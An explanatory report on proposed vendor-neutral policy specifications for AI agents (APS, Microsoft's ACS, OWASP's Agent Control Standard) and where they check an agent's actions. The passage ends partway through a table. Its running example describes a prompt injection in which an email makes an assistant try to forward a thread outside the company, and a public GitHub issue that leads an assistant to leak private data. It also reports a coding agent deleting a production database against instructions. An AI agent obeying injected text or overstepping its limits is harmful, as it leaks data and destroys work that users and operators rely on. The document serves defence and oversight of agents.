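# Vendor-neutral policy specifications for AI agents: what they would define, how conformance could be tested, and whether they will be adopted

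## What is an agent policy, and what would a common specification replace?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the next step and acts by calling tools, which are functions that read a mailbox, query a database or send a message. An agent policy is a set of machine-readable rules about what an agent may receive, do or say, applied by software outside the model. How a team attaches these rules currently depends on the agent's framework (the library that supplies its basic components), model and cloud service. In 2026 several groups published draft specifications intended to let a company write its rules once and have them enforced the same way across frameworks, models and cloud services.

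"Policy" has several meanings. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, it covers any statement of how an entity ought to behave. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, a survey from IBM Research, Baracaldo (2026) found that people use the word for privacy law, content rules, refund terms and access permissions, while reinforcement learning researchers use it for a trained model. She defines it as requirements that a machine can enforce once someone has specified them. A law such as the GDPR doesn't meet that definition until someone has broken it down into separate rules.

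### One run of a mail assistant

Suppose a company with the mail domain example.com gives its staff a mail assistant. An employee writes to the assistant that a customer disputes a charge on a certain card number, and asks it to find the complaint and send a summary to the billing team. The assistant's software combines this message with standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of available tools, and sends the resulting prompt to the model.

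To read the customer's email, the model emits a structured request, here a tool call with the name read_mail and a search term as its argument, and other code carries it out. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, which documents the company's Claude models, a model "never runs anything on its own". The software adds the text of the email to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then emits a second tool call, send_email, with a recipient and a body. The software sends the email, adds a confirmation to the prompt and calls the model once more. This time the model produces only a reply to the employee, and the run ends.

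Coding agents follow the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex appends the output of every tool call to the prompt before the next model call, and notes that there can be hundreds of tool calls between one user message and the final reply. Ordinary code handles the data at each step, and any step can serve as an interception point, a defined moment at which software checks a policy. Web search and a few other tools are exceptions because Anthropic's own servers execute the call, and the customer's application usually sees the request and the result together afterwards. The customer can leave such a tool switched off, but the customer's code generally runs too late to stop an individual call.

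The company in this example wants three rules:

- **Input:** the software masks card numbers before a message reaches the model.
- **Tool call:** send_email may go only to addresses at example.com.
- **Output:** the software masks national identity numbers in replies.

These three sentences are about as simple as real rules get, but two teams could implement them and mask different things. The customer's email may also contain a card number, and it reaches the model as a tool result, not as the employee's message. An identity number in the body of an outgoing email is not, strictly, in a reply.

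### Why a rule in the prompt is only a request

The easiest way to impose the mail rule is to write "send email only to colleagues" in the system prompt. But this is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. If the customer's complaint included an instruction to forward the whole thread to an address at example.net, the model might make that tool call.

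Better wording does not remove the problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases. A database can keep commands and data apart, so programmers can prevent attacks that smuggle commands in as data. A language model receives both in one stream of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability, and advises designers to rely on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

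Rules in prompts also fail when nobody is attacking. Baracaldo recounts a case in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing; she calls this style of control "Pretty Please" enforcement. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites an evaluation of open-source contribution rules in which four models complied 0% of the time with rules that required rejecting a contribution, and putting the exact rule text into the prompt did not help. Sometimes the model lacks the facts it needs to follow a rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a harmlessly named file in a shared folder, whose sensitivity appears nowhere in what the model reads. Prompt rules still lower the rate of bad actions, and Baracaldo recommends keeping them as guidance, but they can't stop an action once the model has issued the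 request for it.

Developers who write such rules often cannot tell which ones will be enforced. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a classifier marked 870 passages as security rules. Only about 4 to 16% of these rules matched one of Claude Code's built-in controls, which block an action before it happens. The share depended on how closely the control had to fit, and the files do not show which rules have a match. For example, "Never run npm publish" has a matching control because software can recognise the command, but "Never put customer secrets in logs" does not, because something must first judge what a secret is. Some of the unmatched rules may still be enforceable, since Yan left out controls that need extra code. The sample also came from a relevance-ranked search on GitHub, so it may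 not be representative.

### Deciding and enforcing

Security engineers have long split the work of applying a policy between two components. A decision point evaluates the policy and returns a decision, such as allow or deny. An enforcement point, located where the action happens, requests the decision and carries it out.

In the mail assistant, the enforcement point could be a few lines of code between the model's send_email request and the function that sends mail. Those lines give the decision point the context, which is structured data about the current step, including the tool's name, the recipient, and perhaps the employee's role. The decision point compares the recipient's domain with example.com. For the address at example.net, it returns deny, and the enforcement point does not call the mail function, regardless of what the injected text persuaded the model to request.

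Baracaldo cites the Linux kernel as a precedent for this arrangement. The kernel has fixed hooks at security-relevant places in its code, and an administrator can plug different security modules into them without modifying the kernel. Agent builders would like similar fixed places for checks, with rules that a security team can change without modifying the agent. The protection depends on where the hooks are, though. The check on send_email protects very little if the assistant can also send mail through shell commands.

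A policy's effect also depends on when it is evaluated. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warn against systems that check permissions only once, at startup. An attacker who later takes over a component can exploit the outdated permission. The agencies want central decision points that evaluate every action.

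Few companies need to write a decision point from scratch. A policy engine is a general program that evaluates rules against structured data and returns the result. Open Policy Agent, whose rule language is Rego, and Cedar are the two most often mentioned in connection with agents. An engine needs no built-in knowledge of email to check a field called "recipient" against a rule, and the same program could decide who may open a hospital record. It can also log each decision. Pan, an engineer, writes in the April 2026 blog post *Policy-as-Code for Agents* that this matters because a refusal by the model and a denial by the policy can look identical in a transcript, but only the denial is evidence that a rule worked. A different prompt might have changed the model's answer.

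An enforcement point does not always receive a valid decision. For example, the network may drop, the rule may contain an error, or the context may lack the recipient field. An enforcement point that fails closed then blocks the step, and one that fails open lets it through. Under the card-number rule, failing closed blocks the employee's message until someone repairs the fault, while failing open lets the card number reach the model. The agencies prefer a safe stop, with the agent escalating uncertain cases to a human reviewer. That is sensible for payments but less obviously so for an assistant that hundreds of people need all day, so a policy format should at least make the choice visible.

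### Where agent rules live today

In June 2026 Microsoft announced its Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open-source draft. The announcement began with a problem Microsoft had heard about from customers, whose rules were kept in five kinds of places, often several at once.

System prompts are the usual first line of defence, but they have the weakness already described. Checks in application code are much stronger, because a programmer can put an "if" statement inside the send_email function that no prompt can override. Microsoft complains that these checks are hard to find, audit and reuse. If the sales department builds a second assistant in another framework, someone has to write the statement again. When the company acquires a second mail domain, someone has to find and update every copy.

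Framework callbacks are functions that a framework runs at set moments, such as just before a tool call. They put the check in the right place, but each framework has its own kind, so a company with three frameworks has to write the mail rule three times, and its security team can't read it in one place. Coverage can be incomplete even within one product. In Codex, as Bolin explains, the sandbox applies only to the built-in shell tool, and tools that a user connects from other servers have to supply their own protection. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) adds that an agent that can write and run code could tamper with checks inside its own process.

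Input and output classifiers are programs, often models, that check for risky text such as attempted injections or personal data. They work well enough for the two masking rules. But they usually lack information about the rest of the run, such as which tool is about to execute or what the agent read five steps earlier. Kaptein and colleagues describe a filter that can detect a social security number in an email but cannot detect that the agent wrote the email just after reading confidential deal documents.

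Policy engines have nearly the opposite problem. They are mature and deterministic, and they can evaluate any fact supplied as structured data. But they contain nothing about the agent loop, so someone still has to decide when to consult the engine, which facts to collect first, and what the agent's software does with the result.

Microsoft described this fragmentation while introducing its own solution, so its account needs independent support. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, which have no product to sell, recommend controls wherever information enters or leaves an agent, and they list immature standards among the things that make agents risky. Baracaldo of IBM, which also sells in this market, likewise finds no single control plane, since existing tools each handle a limited range of policies. There is little dispute about the fragmentation, but it is less clear that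 the solution must be a shared format. A company that uses one framework and one cloud could follow the agencies' advice with a single vendor's product, so the case for a common specification rests mainly on organisations that use several frameworks or clouds.

A common specification would replace only the custom code that connects prompts, classifiers and rule engines to each agent, along with the duplicate rules inside that code. Prompts would still guide the model, classifiers would still find card numbers, and an engine would still evaluate the rules. *Machine-readable governance*, a September 2026 post from the non-profit Open Data Institute, questions whether static rules are fit for agents that change context within seconds, and no format settles that by itself.

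### What a specification consists of

A technical specification is precise enough that two teams working independently can build software that behaves alike. It must first define data formats. If one framework calls the recipient "to" and another calls it "recipient_address", a single mail rule cannot work in both until both use the same name for the field and put it in the same place in the context.

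The specification would also set out required behaviour. Since 1997, internet standards have used capitalised words to show how binding a requirement is. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks one that an implementer may set aside for good reason. A specification might state that an enforcement point MUST NOT run a tool after a deny decision and SHOULD log that decision. A product that skips the logging for good reason would still conform.

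Most projects add a reference implementation, which is a working program that demonstrates the text, and a test suite, which pairs fixed inputs with the results that every conforming product must give. For the mail rule, one test would supply a recipient at example.net, and the required result would be a deny. The Agent Policy Specification (APS), a small independent draft, has the same parts. It aims to define a data model, a policy interface and an enforcement contract. Its status table lists the core text as in progress, one reference implementation as pre-release, and the test suite as planned. A project also has to decide which is right when the text and the program disagree. For ACS, Microsoft treats the text as correct and any deviation as a bug in the program.

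### Three meanings of "vendor-neutral"

APS describes itself as vendor-neutral, and Microsoft presents ACS as independent of any framework, runtime or policy engine. "Vendor-neutral" can mean three different things.

"Vendor-neutral" can mean that the format names no product. The mail rule then refers to a tool call named send_email rather than to a LangChain callback or an Azure setting, so the company can change frameworks without rewriting the rule.

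"Vendor-neutral" can mean that anyone is both allowed and able to implement the specification. Microsoft gave permission by releasing ACS under the MIT licence, which lets others use and modify the material freely. It is harder to show that others are able to implement it. In Microsoft's announcement, a Python program and a Node program reach the same decision about an outgoing email, but both load the same core library, so their agreement is little evidence that an outsider could build a matching product from the text alone.

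"Vendor-neutral" can also mean that no single company decides what the specification becomes. One company can still control a format that is tied to no product and has a generous licence. The example file in Microsoft's announcement has the version number 0.3.1-beta, which suggests that field names and rules may still change. A company that has written many policies in the format will want to know who makes those changes, and whether anyone outside Microsoft can refuse one.

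## Which specifications have been proposed, and who controls them?

Microsoft still makes those decisions for ACS, as far as public documents show. ACS is part of the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source bundle that also covers agents' identities, sandboxing and audit logs. When Microsoft released the toolkit on 2 April 2026, it intended to hand the project to a foundation for community governance. The consultancy Rubinlake reports in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an undated assessment covering releases up to June, that the move had not happened and that one maintainer had made most of the contributions. *From Intent to Enforcement* (Sameki, 2026), the abstract of a Microsoft talk planned for 16 December, still presents ACS as an open specification and doesn't mention a foundation.

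Outsiders have some say. In May the toolkit added a charter, a governance document, a list of maintainers and a formal process for proposing changes, according to Microsoft's *Releases* list. The MIT licence also allows anyone who disagrees with Microsoft's decisions to copy the text and develop it separately, though a separate version is of little use to a company that chose ACS to have a single format.

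### One version number for two versions of ACS

ACS has already split in this way inside Microsoft. The Agent Governance Toolkit has its own copy of the ACS source, and the toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* lists how this copy differs from the original, "upstream ACS". In Microsoft's June launch article, a policy could allow, warn, deny or escalate, and could attach an effect such as redaction. The toolkit's copy has no effects but adds a fifth decision, transform, which supplies the altered content. It also adds Cedar as a built-in rule language beside Rego, and a section that configures the approval system for escalated actions.

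Both versions are numbered 0.3.1-beta, so a developer who receives a policy file with that number can't tell from the number alone whether the card-number rule should do its masking through an effect or a transform decision.

The Agent Control Specification (ACS) is still changing, as is normal for a young project. Its website, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, labels it a public preview and says that details of the policy file may change before general release. Microsoft published ten releases of the surrounding toolkit between 22 April and 9 June 2026, and one of them merged 45 Python packages into five, a breaking change for existing users. Descriptions of ACS also differed at launch. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) counted five checkpoints in an agent's run, while the main launch article counted eight.

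### What the endorsements of ACS are worth

At launch, Microsoft named two customers, KPMG and the security company Zscaler, and nine partners, including IBM, the agent framework CrewAI and the monitoring company Arize AI. It said these organisations had endorsed ACS and were building integrations and reference implementations.

Microsoft publishes the endorsers' statements on the ACS website, and they vary in strength. KPMG and the network company Aviatrix both refer to their experience in a private preview, so they had at least tried ACS. IBM's statement is the strongest, since it mentions agents built for clients, but it appears twice in nearly the same words, attributed to two different IBM employees. Zscaler's statement is about agent identity and doesn't mention ACS. Bigspin's praises AgentShield, which may be an earlier name for ACS.

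These statements suggest interest in ACS, but they are weak evidence that it is being used. None of them gives a number of agents or describes an action that ACS blocked, and Rubinlake found no cited production deployments of the wider toolkit. The list does not include Amazon or Google, Microsoft's largest rivals in cloud computing, or the model developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Support from these four companies would matter most for a format meant to work everywhere. Microsoft can write adapters for other companies' products, and its toolkit has included one for agents on Amazon's Bedrock service since May, but Amazon is not obliged to keep that adapter working.

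Microsoft is meanwhile bringing ACS into its own products. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a guide to using ACS on Foundry, its platform for building agents. This integration may well give ACS its first large group of users, though they would be Microsoft customers.

### The other ACS, now at OWASP

Another project with the initials ACS, the Agent Control Standard, released version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026, six days before Microsoft announced its ACS. It also uses the MIT licence. Its coordinators included Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, and Rock Lambros, Zenity's director of AI standards. In September, OWASP (2026), a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, announced that its GenAI Security Project had received the standard as a donation. Microsoft's ACS has not moved to a neutral body.

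The two specifications standardise different things. The OWASP standard mainly covers hooks, which are callbacks that run before a step takes effect. A hook sends the tool, its arguments, the identity involved and earlier turns to a separate "Guardian Agent", which can permit, deny, modify, ask about or defer the action (Fogel, 2026, *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*). Despite its name, the Guardian acts as a decision point. The agent and the Guardian exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a common format for calling functions in another program.

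Many coding agents already have some form of hook. *AARM and the Case for Standardizing*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, lists Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and GitHub Copilot among others, and argues that their makers arrived at the same pattern independently. The OWASP standard would give these hooks one message format, so that a security product would need only one connection instead of one per agent.

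It does not supply a format for the rules themselves. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) says the standard leaves "policy semantics to the Guardian". OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* promises controls that are portable across agent frameworks, and the company with the mail assistant could connect a single Guardian to three frameworks and write the rule about example.com once. But if the company later switched to another vendor's Guardian, it might have to write the rule again.

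Microsoft's ACS has roughly the opposite strengths. Its policy file states where the mail rule applies and points to the Rego code that contains the rule, so the rule can move with the file, but only to software that supports ACS. In principle, a company whose Guardian ran Microsoft's engine internally would have both kinds of portability.

Leaving the rules to the Guardian suits the companies behind the OWASP standard. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor and sells runtime guardrails for agents. A common hook format makes such a product easier to attach to any agent, while the customer's rules stay in the vendor's own format. The design is still reasonable, because a message format is probably easier to agree on than a rule language, and security teams may prefer to choose their own rule language. But the standard only partly helps a company that wants to write its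 rules once and keep them when it changes suppliers, because it doesn't define a common format for the rules.

In other respects, the Agent Control Standard covers more than Microsoft's specification. Its hooks include those for reading and writing memory, retrieving documents and starting a subagent. It also extends existing log formats to record what agents do, and software inventories to list an agent's models, tools and other components as they change. A product has to implement only a small core, and its maker can choose among optional profiles for the rest. Two products that follow the standard may therefore share little beyond the core.

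There is also little evidence that this standard is in use. Pillar reports that it is adopting the standard across its platform, and example adapters exist for Claude Code and Cursor. In a post dated 2 June, Fogel described the standard as the first open, MIT-licensed specification for governing agents at runtime. Microsoft launched its own MIT-licensed specification the same day.

The donation made OWASP, which has no agent platform to sell, the host of the standard. It does not show whether people outside Zenity now write and approve the changes. According to the launch release, which predates the donation, no single company "owns, controls or commercially gates" the specification, but both of its named coordinators worked for the same company at the time.

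### APS and the smaller drafts

The Agent Policy Specification (APS) had no visible sponsor in May 2026, when its home page and introduction named no author or company and listed no users. The project was then in a self-described "concept and specification design phase", with a pre-release implementation in TypeScript and another planned in Java. APS describes a layer between an agent and its language model, with three interception points, and leaves out the inventories, identity features and session events of the larger projects. This small scope would help implementers, who could write the three checks from a short text without borrowing anyone's code, but the text is not finished.

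The Agent Policy Specification has the Apache 2.0 licence, which includes an explicit patent licence from contributors, while the MIT licence doesn't mention patents. Both are software licences, so it is less clear what patent rights either gives a company that reads the specification and writes its own program from scratch. Standards bodies usually have separate patent rules for this reason, and a lawyer at a large company would probably ask about them before approving any of these drafts.

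Other small drafts cover some of the same topics. The Agent Identity Protocol concerns tool calls made over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Others include HushSpec, OpenPort and Agent Policy. Oracle's Agent Spec, a format for describing agents, may also gain policy rules. In May Microsoft proposed adding a schema for limiting how often an agent may call a tool and for requiring an approval or a justification before a call. Microsoft said its toolkit would adopt the schema once the Agent Spec project had accepted it. Microsoft has thus backed at least two efforts to specify rules for tool calls, including Oracle's.

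### What an Internet-Draft is

Some proposals are Internet-Drafts, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes but anyone can submit. They look authoritative because the IETF writes many of the internet's technical standards, including those for email and the web.

An individual draft has no formal standing until a working group, the volunteers responsible for a topic, adopts it. Adoption transfers control of the text from the original authors to the group, and the file name then normally begins with "draft-ietf". The group may still rewrite or abandon the draft. If its members agree on a final text, the wider IETF reviews it, and a steering group decides whether to approve it for publication as a numbered document called an RFC, though only some RFCs are standards.

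*AOCL* (2026), a recent Internet-Draft published in August, starts from the observation that no widely adopted standard exists for how an agent's actions pass through identity checks, policy enforcement, execution and audit. It will expire on 4 March 2027 unless it is updated, because Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months. Its front matter carries the standard warning that such drafts should be cited only as "work in progress". If a vendor advertises support for an IETF draft, the buyer should ask whether a working group has adopted it and which revision the product follows.

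### The alternative of buying from a cloud provider

A company can buy policy checks as part of a cloud service without waiting for these drafts. *HGC* (2026), a paper on how organisations keep control when they change agent providers, reviewed the public documentation of four enterprise platforms, from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Salesforce. It reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore checks tool calls against policies at a gateway, a service that the calls pass through. A customer can have the gateway enforce its decisions or only log them. Logging them first is a sensible way to try out a new rule before it blocks people's work.

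Amazon writes these policies in Cedar, a language it created and released as open source. Microsoft's toolkit also accepts Cedar. But Amazon owns the gateway and decides which facts it passes to a rule. If the company using the mail assistant moves it to another cloud, it can keep the text of the rule but has to rebuild everything around it. The policy check also covers only tool calls, so on its own it would enforce the rule about example.com but would not mask card numbers in an employee's message.

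*HGC* proposes that a company keep its own host software instead of relying on a shared format. The host holds the company's decisions and unresolved restrictions, and continues to enforce them when a replacement agent runtime takes over. This would reduce dependence on the agent's provider, but the company would have to build and maintain the host.

### How the candidates score on vendor neutrality

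Four of the candidates are well enough documented to compare on the three meanings of "vendor-neutral".

| Candidate | Licence and latest known state | Does the format avoid naming products? | May others implement it, and can they? | Is it free of one company's control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS | Apache 2.0; in design, May 2026 | Yes | They may; the text is unfinished | Unclear, with no owner named |
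| ACS (Microsoft) | MIT; 0.3.1-beta, public preview | Mostly; some parts now depend on Microsoft's toolkit | They may; Microsoft's own kits share one core | No |
| Agent Control Standard (OWASP) | MIT; 0.1.0 | Yes, but it has no rule format | They may; adapters exist and Pillar is adopting it | Formally yes; Zenity staff coordinated it at launch |
| Bedrock AgentCore policies (Amazon) | Commercial service | No | Only the Cedar language is open | No |

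Some of the abbreviations are also ambiguous. Fogel and *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* both use "ACS" for the OWASP standard, while Sameki uses it for Microsoft's specification. "APS" can also stand for the Agent Passport System. "AAIF" refers to both a file format and the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which the Linux Foundation set up to host MCP and other agent projects. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that this foundation, OWASP and NIST are all defining rules for agents without formal coordination, although it expects their work to converge. Until it does, a contract that requires "ACS support" should give the specification's full name and version number and, for Microsoft's specification, state whether it means the toolkit's copy or the original.

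## Where in an agent's run is a policy checked, and what can the check see?

APS and Microsoft's ACS each define a fixed set of interception points, three in APS and eight in ACS, and the context the decision point receives at each one. (From here on, "ACS" means only Microsoft's specification.) A rule works only if the text it concerns passes through one of these points and the context contains the facts the rule mentions. Even the mail assistant's three simple rules have trouble meeting the first condition.

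### The three checks in APS

In the Agent Policy Specification's *Core Concepts*, the input check runs when the agent sends messages to the model. The tool-call check runs after the model requests a tool and before the tool executes. The output check runs after the model produces a response and before the agent receives it. Each check has its own context format.

| Check | Context | Fields |
|---|---|---|
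| Input | InputContext | messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content; metadata |
| Tool call | ToolCallContext | tool_name; arguments; calling_message (the assistant message that made the request); metadata |
| Output | OutputContext | response (an assistant message); metadata |

The metadata consists of an agent identifier, a session identifier and a timestamp. It has no field for the user, so a rule that depends on the user's role needs an extension.

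The input check runs every time the agent calls the model. The mail assistant calls the model three times in one run and sends the whole conversation each time, so the check runs three times on a growing list of messages. One message can therefore cause repeated denials. A sample rule in the Agent Policy Specification's *Input Policy* denies any request in which some message contains a US social security number. If an employee pasted in such a number, the rule would deny that request and every later one in the session, until the agent removed the message from its history. Masking the number would let the session continue.

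The tool-call check receives much less information. The Agent Policy Specification's *ToolCallContext* includes the assistant message behind the request but not the earlier conversation. The check can therefore compare a recipient with example.com, but it can't establish whether the employee asked for an email or what the agent had read beforehand.

### The eight checks in ACS

ACS covers the run from the start of a session to its end. The table follows the definitions in the Agent Governance Toolkit and gives the nearest APS check for each point.

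| ACS point | What the policy examines | Nearest APS check |
|---|---|---|
| agent_startup | Settings and metadata, before the session begins | None |
| input | The outside request, before the agent loop begins | None |
| pre_model_call | Messages, context and tool definitions, before each model call | Input |
| post_model_call | The model's response, before the agent's software acts on it | Output |
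| pre_tool_call | One tool call, before it executes | Tool call |
| post_tool_call | One tool result, before it returns to the agent | None |
| output | The complete final reply, before the user receives it | None |
| agent_shutdown | Metadata and summaries, before the session closes | None |

APS and ACS both use the words "input" and "output", but for different moments in an agent's run. The APS input check covers every message on its way to the model, so its ACS counterpart is pre_model_call. ACS's input point covers only the employee's request, so moving the card-number rule there from the APS input check would weaken it.

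A company can't add its own points to the list of eight, for example for writing to memory or starting a subagent, both of which the OWASP standard covers. Each point takes only one policy, so a company that wants to mask card numbers and look for injected instructions at the same point has to put both rules in that policy. These limits apply to the public preview, whose latest .NET package, Microsoft's *AgentControlSpecification 0.3.1-beta.1*, dates from 27 July 2026.

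At every point the policy receives one structured object, the policy input, with five parts. For the send_email call they are:

- **intervention_point:** the name of the point, here pre_tool_call.
- **policy_target:** the value under examination, here the recipient and body of the email.
- **snapshot:** everything the host has supplied, such as the employee's role, earlier tool calls and approvals. "Host" is Microsoft's word for the software that runs the agent and enforces the decisions.
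- **annotations:** findings from classifiers, language models or outside services that ran before the policy.
- **tool:** the tool's name and the security labels that the company has given it.

Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* shows how ACS assembles these parts for an email tool. The host gives ACS a snapshot that includes the tool's name and arguments, which ACS locates using two paths in the policy file, $.tool_call.name and $.tool_call.args. ACS copies the arguments into policy_target, looks up the tool's name in the policy file's catalogue, adds the matching entry, and passes the whole object to a Rego rule. The rule denies any recipient at example.net but would allow addresses at any other outside domain, so the company in the running example needs the stricter form, which denies every address not at example.com.

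### The mail assistant's run, check by check

In a run with three model calls, two tool calls and no attack, ACS allows fourteen policy checks and APS allows eight. The company needs only a few of them. Now suppose the customer's complaint contains an injected instruction to forward the thread to example.net.

1. The employee's message arrives with a card number in it. An ACS rule can mask the number at the input point. The APS input check runs a moment later, when the agent first calls the model, and can mask it there.
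2. The model requests read_mail. Both specifications provide a check, but none of the company's rules applies and the call goes ahead.
3. The complaint comes back with a second card number and the injected instruction. In ACS, a post_tool_call rule can mask the number, and a classifier can look for the instruction. APS has no check at this moment.
4. The agent calls the model again with the complaint in the prompt. An ACS rule at pre_model_call can examine the entire prompt. APS runs its input check, but its message format has no role for a tool result.
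5. The model follows the instruction and requests send_email with an address at example.net. Both specifications let the company deny this call. If the model then tries the billing team's address, the call passes.
6. The mail function returns a confirmation. ACS can check it, though by now the email has gone.
7. The model writes its reply to the employee. APS can mask an identity number in the model's text, and ACS can do so there or in the finished reply.

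In ACS, the company should attach the card-number rule to pre_model_call, because that point covers both the employee's message and the customer's email. If identity numbers must also be kept out of outgoing emails, the company needs a second masking rule at pre_tool_call, because the body of an email never passes through the output point.

### What APS leaves out

The most serious gap in APS is that it has no check on tool results. Its input rules must not modify tool results, because the draft leaves those to tool-call policies. But the Agent Policy Specification's *Tool Call Policy* has these policies run before the tool executes, so they can never receive its result.

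Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an attack on coding assistants that uses this route. A stranger opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. The assistant reads the issue with a tool, uses its owner's access rights to get the private data, and posts it publicly. An APS implementation could pass the issue text to the input check under the "user" role. A rule could then block the request, but it couldn't tell the stranger's words from the owner's, and masking part of the text would arguably break the ban on modifying tool results.

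Existing frameworks already support checks on tool results. Strands Agents' *Interventions* documents five points where a handler can run in that framework, one of them after each tool call. A handler there can change the result or let it through, but denying the call has no effect because the tool has already run. The check is useful because it can keep text from reaching the model. Even without it, the mail assistant's rule on send_email stops the thread from being forwarded, whatever the model has read. An agent with looser rules on tool calls depends much more on the result check.

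The Agent Policy Specification's *Output Policy* places the APS output check before the model's response reaches the agent, so the check misses anything the agent may add afterwards. If the mail assistant's software inserts the customer's record from a database below the model's text, an identity number in the record reaches the employee unmasked. The early check does allow a rule to stop a bad response before the agent acts on it. ACS has one checkpoint before the agent receives the model's response and another before the final output reaches the user.

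The third limitation is that the Agent Policy Specification's *InputContext* represents a message's content as a string. A photograph of a bank card or a PDF attachment doesn't fit, so an implementer has to leave it out, extract its text or invent an encoding. Two implementers may choose differently, and the same card-number pattern would then run on different text. This is less of a problem for tool arguments, which APS passes as a structured object.

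Adding a fourth role, a fourth check and a richer content field would close most of these gaps, and a specification could avoid all of them and still be small. The project can still make such changes easily, because the packages in the Agent Policy Specification's *TypeScript SDK* are all pre-release and follow the draft.

### Facts that the host must supply

ACS is stateless, meaning it keeps no record of a session between checks. Any history a rule depends on must be in the snapshot. Microsoft's examples are earlier tool calls, accumulated sensitivity, approvals and user history. The same policy file, snapshot and classifier findings always produce the same decision, so an engineer can replay a disputed denial from a saved snapshot. Because ACS keeps no session record, a company can also run many copies of the decision point without synchronising them.

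This makes more work for the host. Suppose the company decides that a manager must approve every email with an attachment. The rule is short, but the host has to record who approved which email and supply that record when the rule is checked. If two servers handle parts of the same session, they have to share the record. ACS can't verify the record, so a host that wrongly reports an approval will get permission to send the email.

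A policy is therefore portable only between hosts that fill the snapshot in the same way. Some mismatches are inconvenient but safe. If a second host stores the tool's name under a different path, ACS finds nothing at the path given in the policy file and denies the call, as the tutorial demonstrates.

A missing fact inside a rule is more dangerous. In Rego, a condition that refers to an absent field doesn't hold. A rule that denies send_email when the snapshot labels the conversation as confidential will therefore never take effect on a host that doesn't supply labels. If the policy allows calls by default, as the tutorial's does, the email goes out. ACS doesn't fail closed, because no error has occurred. A policy author can prevent this by making denial the default, or by testing first that the field exists.

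Microsoft has reduced the problem for users of its own toolkit. Its Python package *agt-policies*, still in alpha, builds snapshots according to a separate document, AGT-SNAPSHOT-1.0, and includes agent and session details and budget counters. Hosts that use the package should supply the same fields, but a host outside the toolkit would have to follow that document as well as ACS.

Other platforms give a policy far fewer facts. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) passes only the tool and its arguments, according to ADK's *Interface ToolCallPolicyContext*. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, documents the tool's input parameters as the only context available in its Bedrock AgentCore gateway, though rules can also use tags on the user's identity. The rule about example.com needs only the recipient, so it could work on either platform. A rule about approvals or earlier tool calls would work only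 if someone built a way to supply those facts. APS has a milder form of the same weakness. Its InputContext permits extra metadata, so two implementations could both add the employee's role under different names.

### Labels that follow the data

Some rules depend on what the agent has already read, such as a ban on posting to a chat channel after opening a confidential document. Information-flow control enforces such rules by labeling everything the agent reads, passing the labels on to whatever the agent derives from it, and checking them against the destination before each tool call.

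Microsoft illustrates the method with an employee, Alex, who asks an assistant to answer unread mail. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another, from Marco, asks about sales, and Marco isn't authorised to know them yet. Priya's email has the label {Alex, Priya}, the people who may read it, and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. Once the assistant has read both emails, anything it writes may draw on both, so only people who could read both sources may read the result:

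{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the set, so the assistant may not send him the reply on its own. Nobody has to judge whether the reply mentions the sales figures. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the set would be {Alex, Marco} and the assistant could send the reply.

In ACS, the host tracks the labels and puts them in the snapshot as ifc.source_labels. The company states in its policy file what each tool may handle. The tutorial, for instance, gives send_email the clearance "internal". A rule then compares the labels with the tool's clearance, and the decision can include new labels for the host to store with the tool's result. But a clearance applies to a whole tool, and send_email can reach both a colleague and a competitor. To handle Marco's case, the rule also has to read the recipient from policy_target.

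Labels are conservative, which can block ordinary work. Every complaint the mail assistant reads comes from outside the company and would count as untrusted. A rule that untrusted text may never influence an important action would stop the assistant from sending the billing team any summary without approval, even though that is its job. Microsoft's sample rule for Teams, its chat service, is more lenient. It allows a message if the context is trusted or if everyone in the channel is already allowed to read the content, and otherwise asks the user. Under a rule like that, an injected instruction could still produce a misleading message to colleagues, but it couldn't send the content to people who aren't allowed to read it.

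Something also has to supply the labels. GitHub's MCP server can now mark issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent has experimental support for such labels with selected tools. Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels for servers that supply none, but someone has to write a labelling function for each tool and choose or write a policy for it.

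### Where the checking software runs

Where the checking software runs limits which interception points it can reach. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) compares four locations in Oathpost, a governance system that Shaw built. In the paper's title, "interception points" means these locations. The second column below describes Oathpost, and the third applies that description to the mail assistant.

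| Location | What it can pass to the decision point | What it misses in the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Library inside the agent | All arguments and the tool's definition, but no network destination | The server that the mail function contacts |
| Gateway in front of an MCP server | The tool's name and arguments; the caller's identity comes from the gateway's settings | Any tool that doesn't use that server |
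| Network proxy | The destination of a web request and the top-level fields of its JSON body | The tool's definition, and mail sent by other means than a web request |
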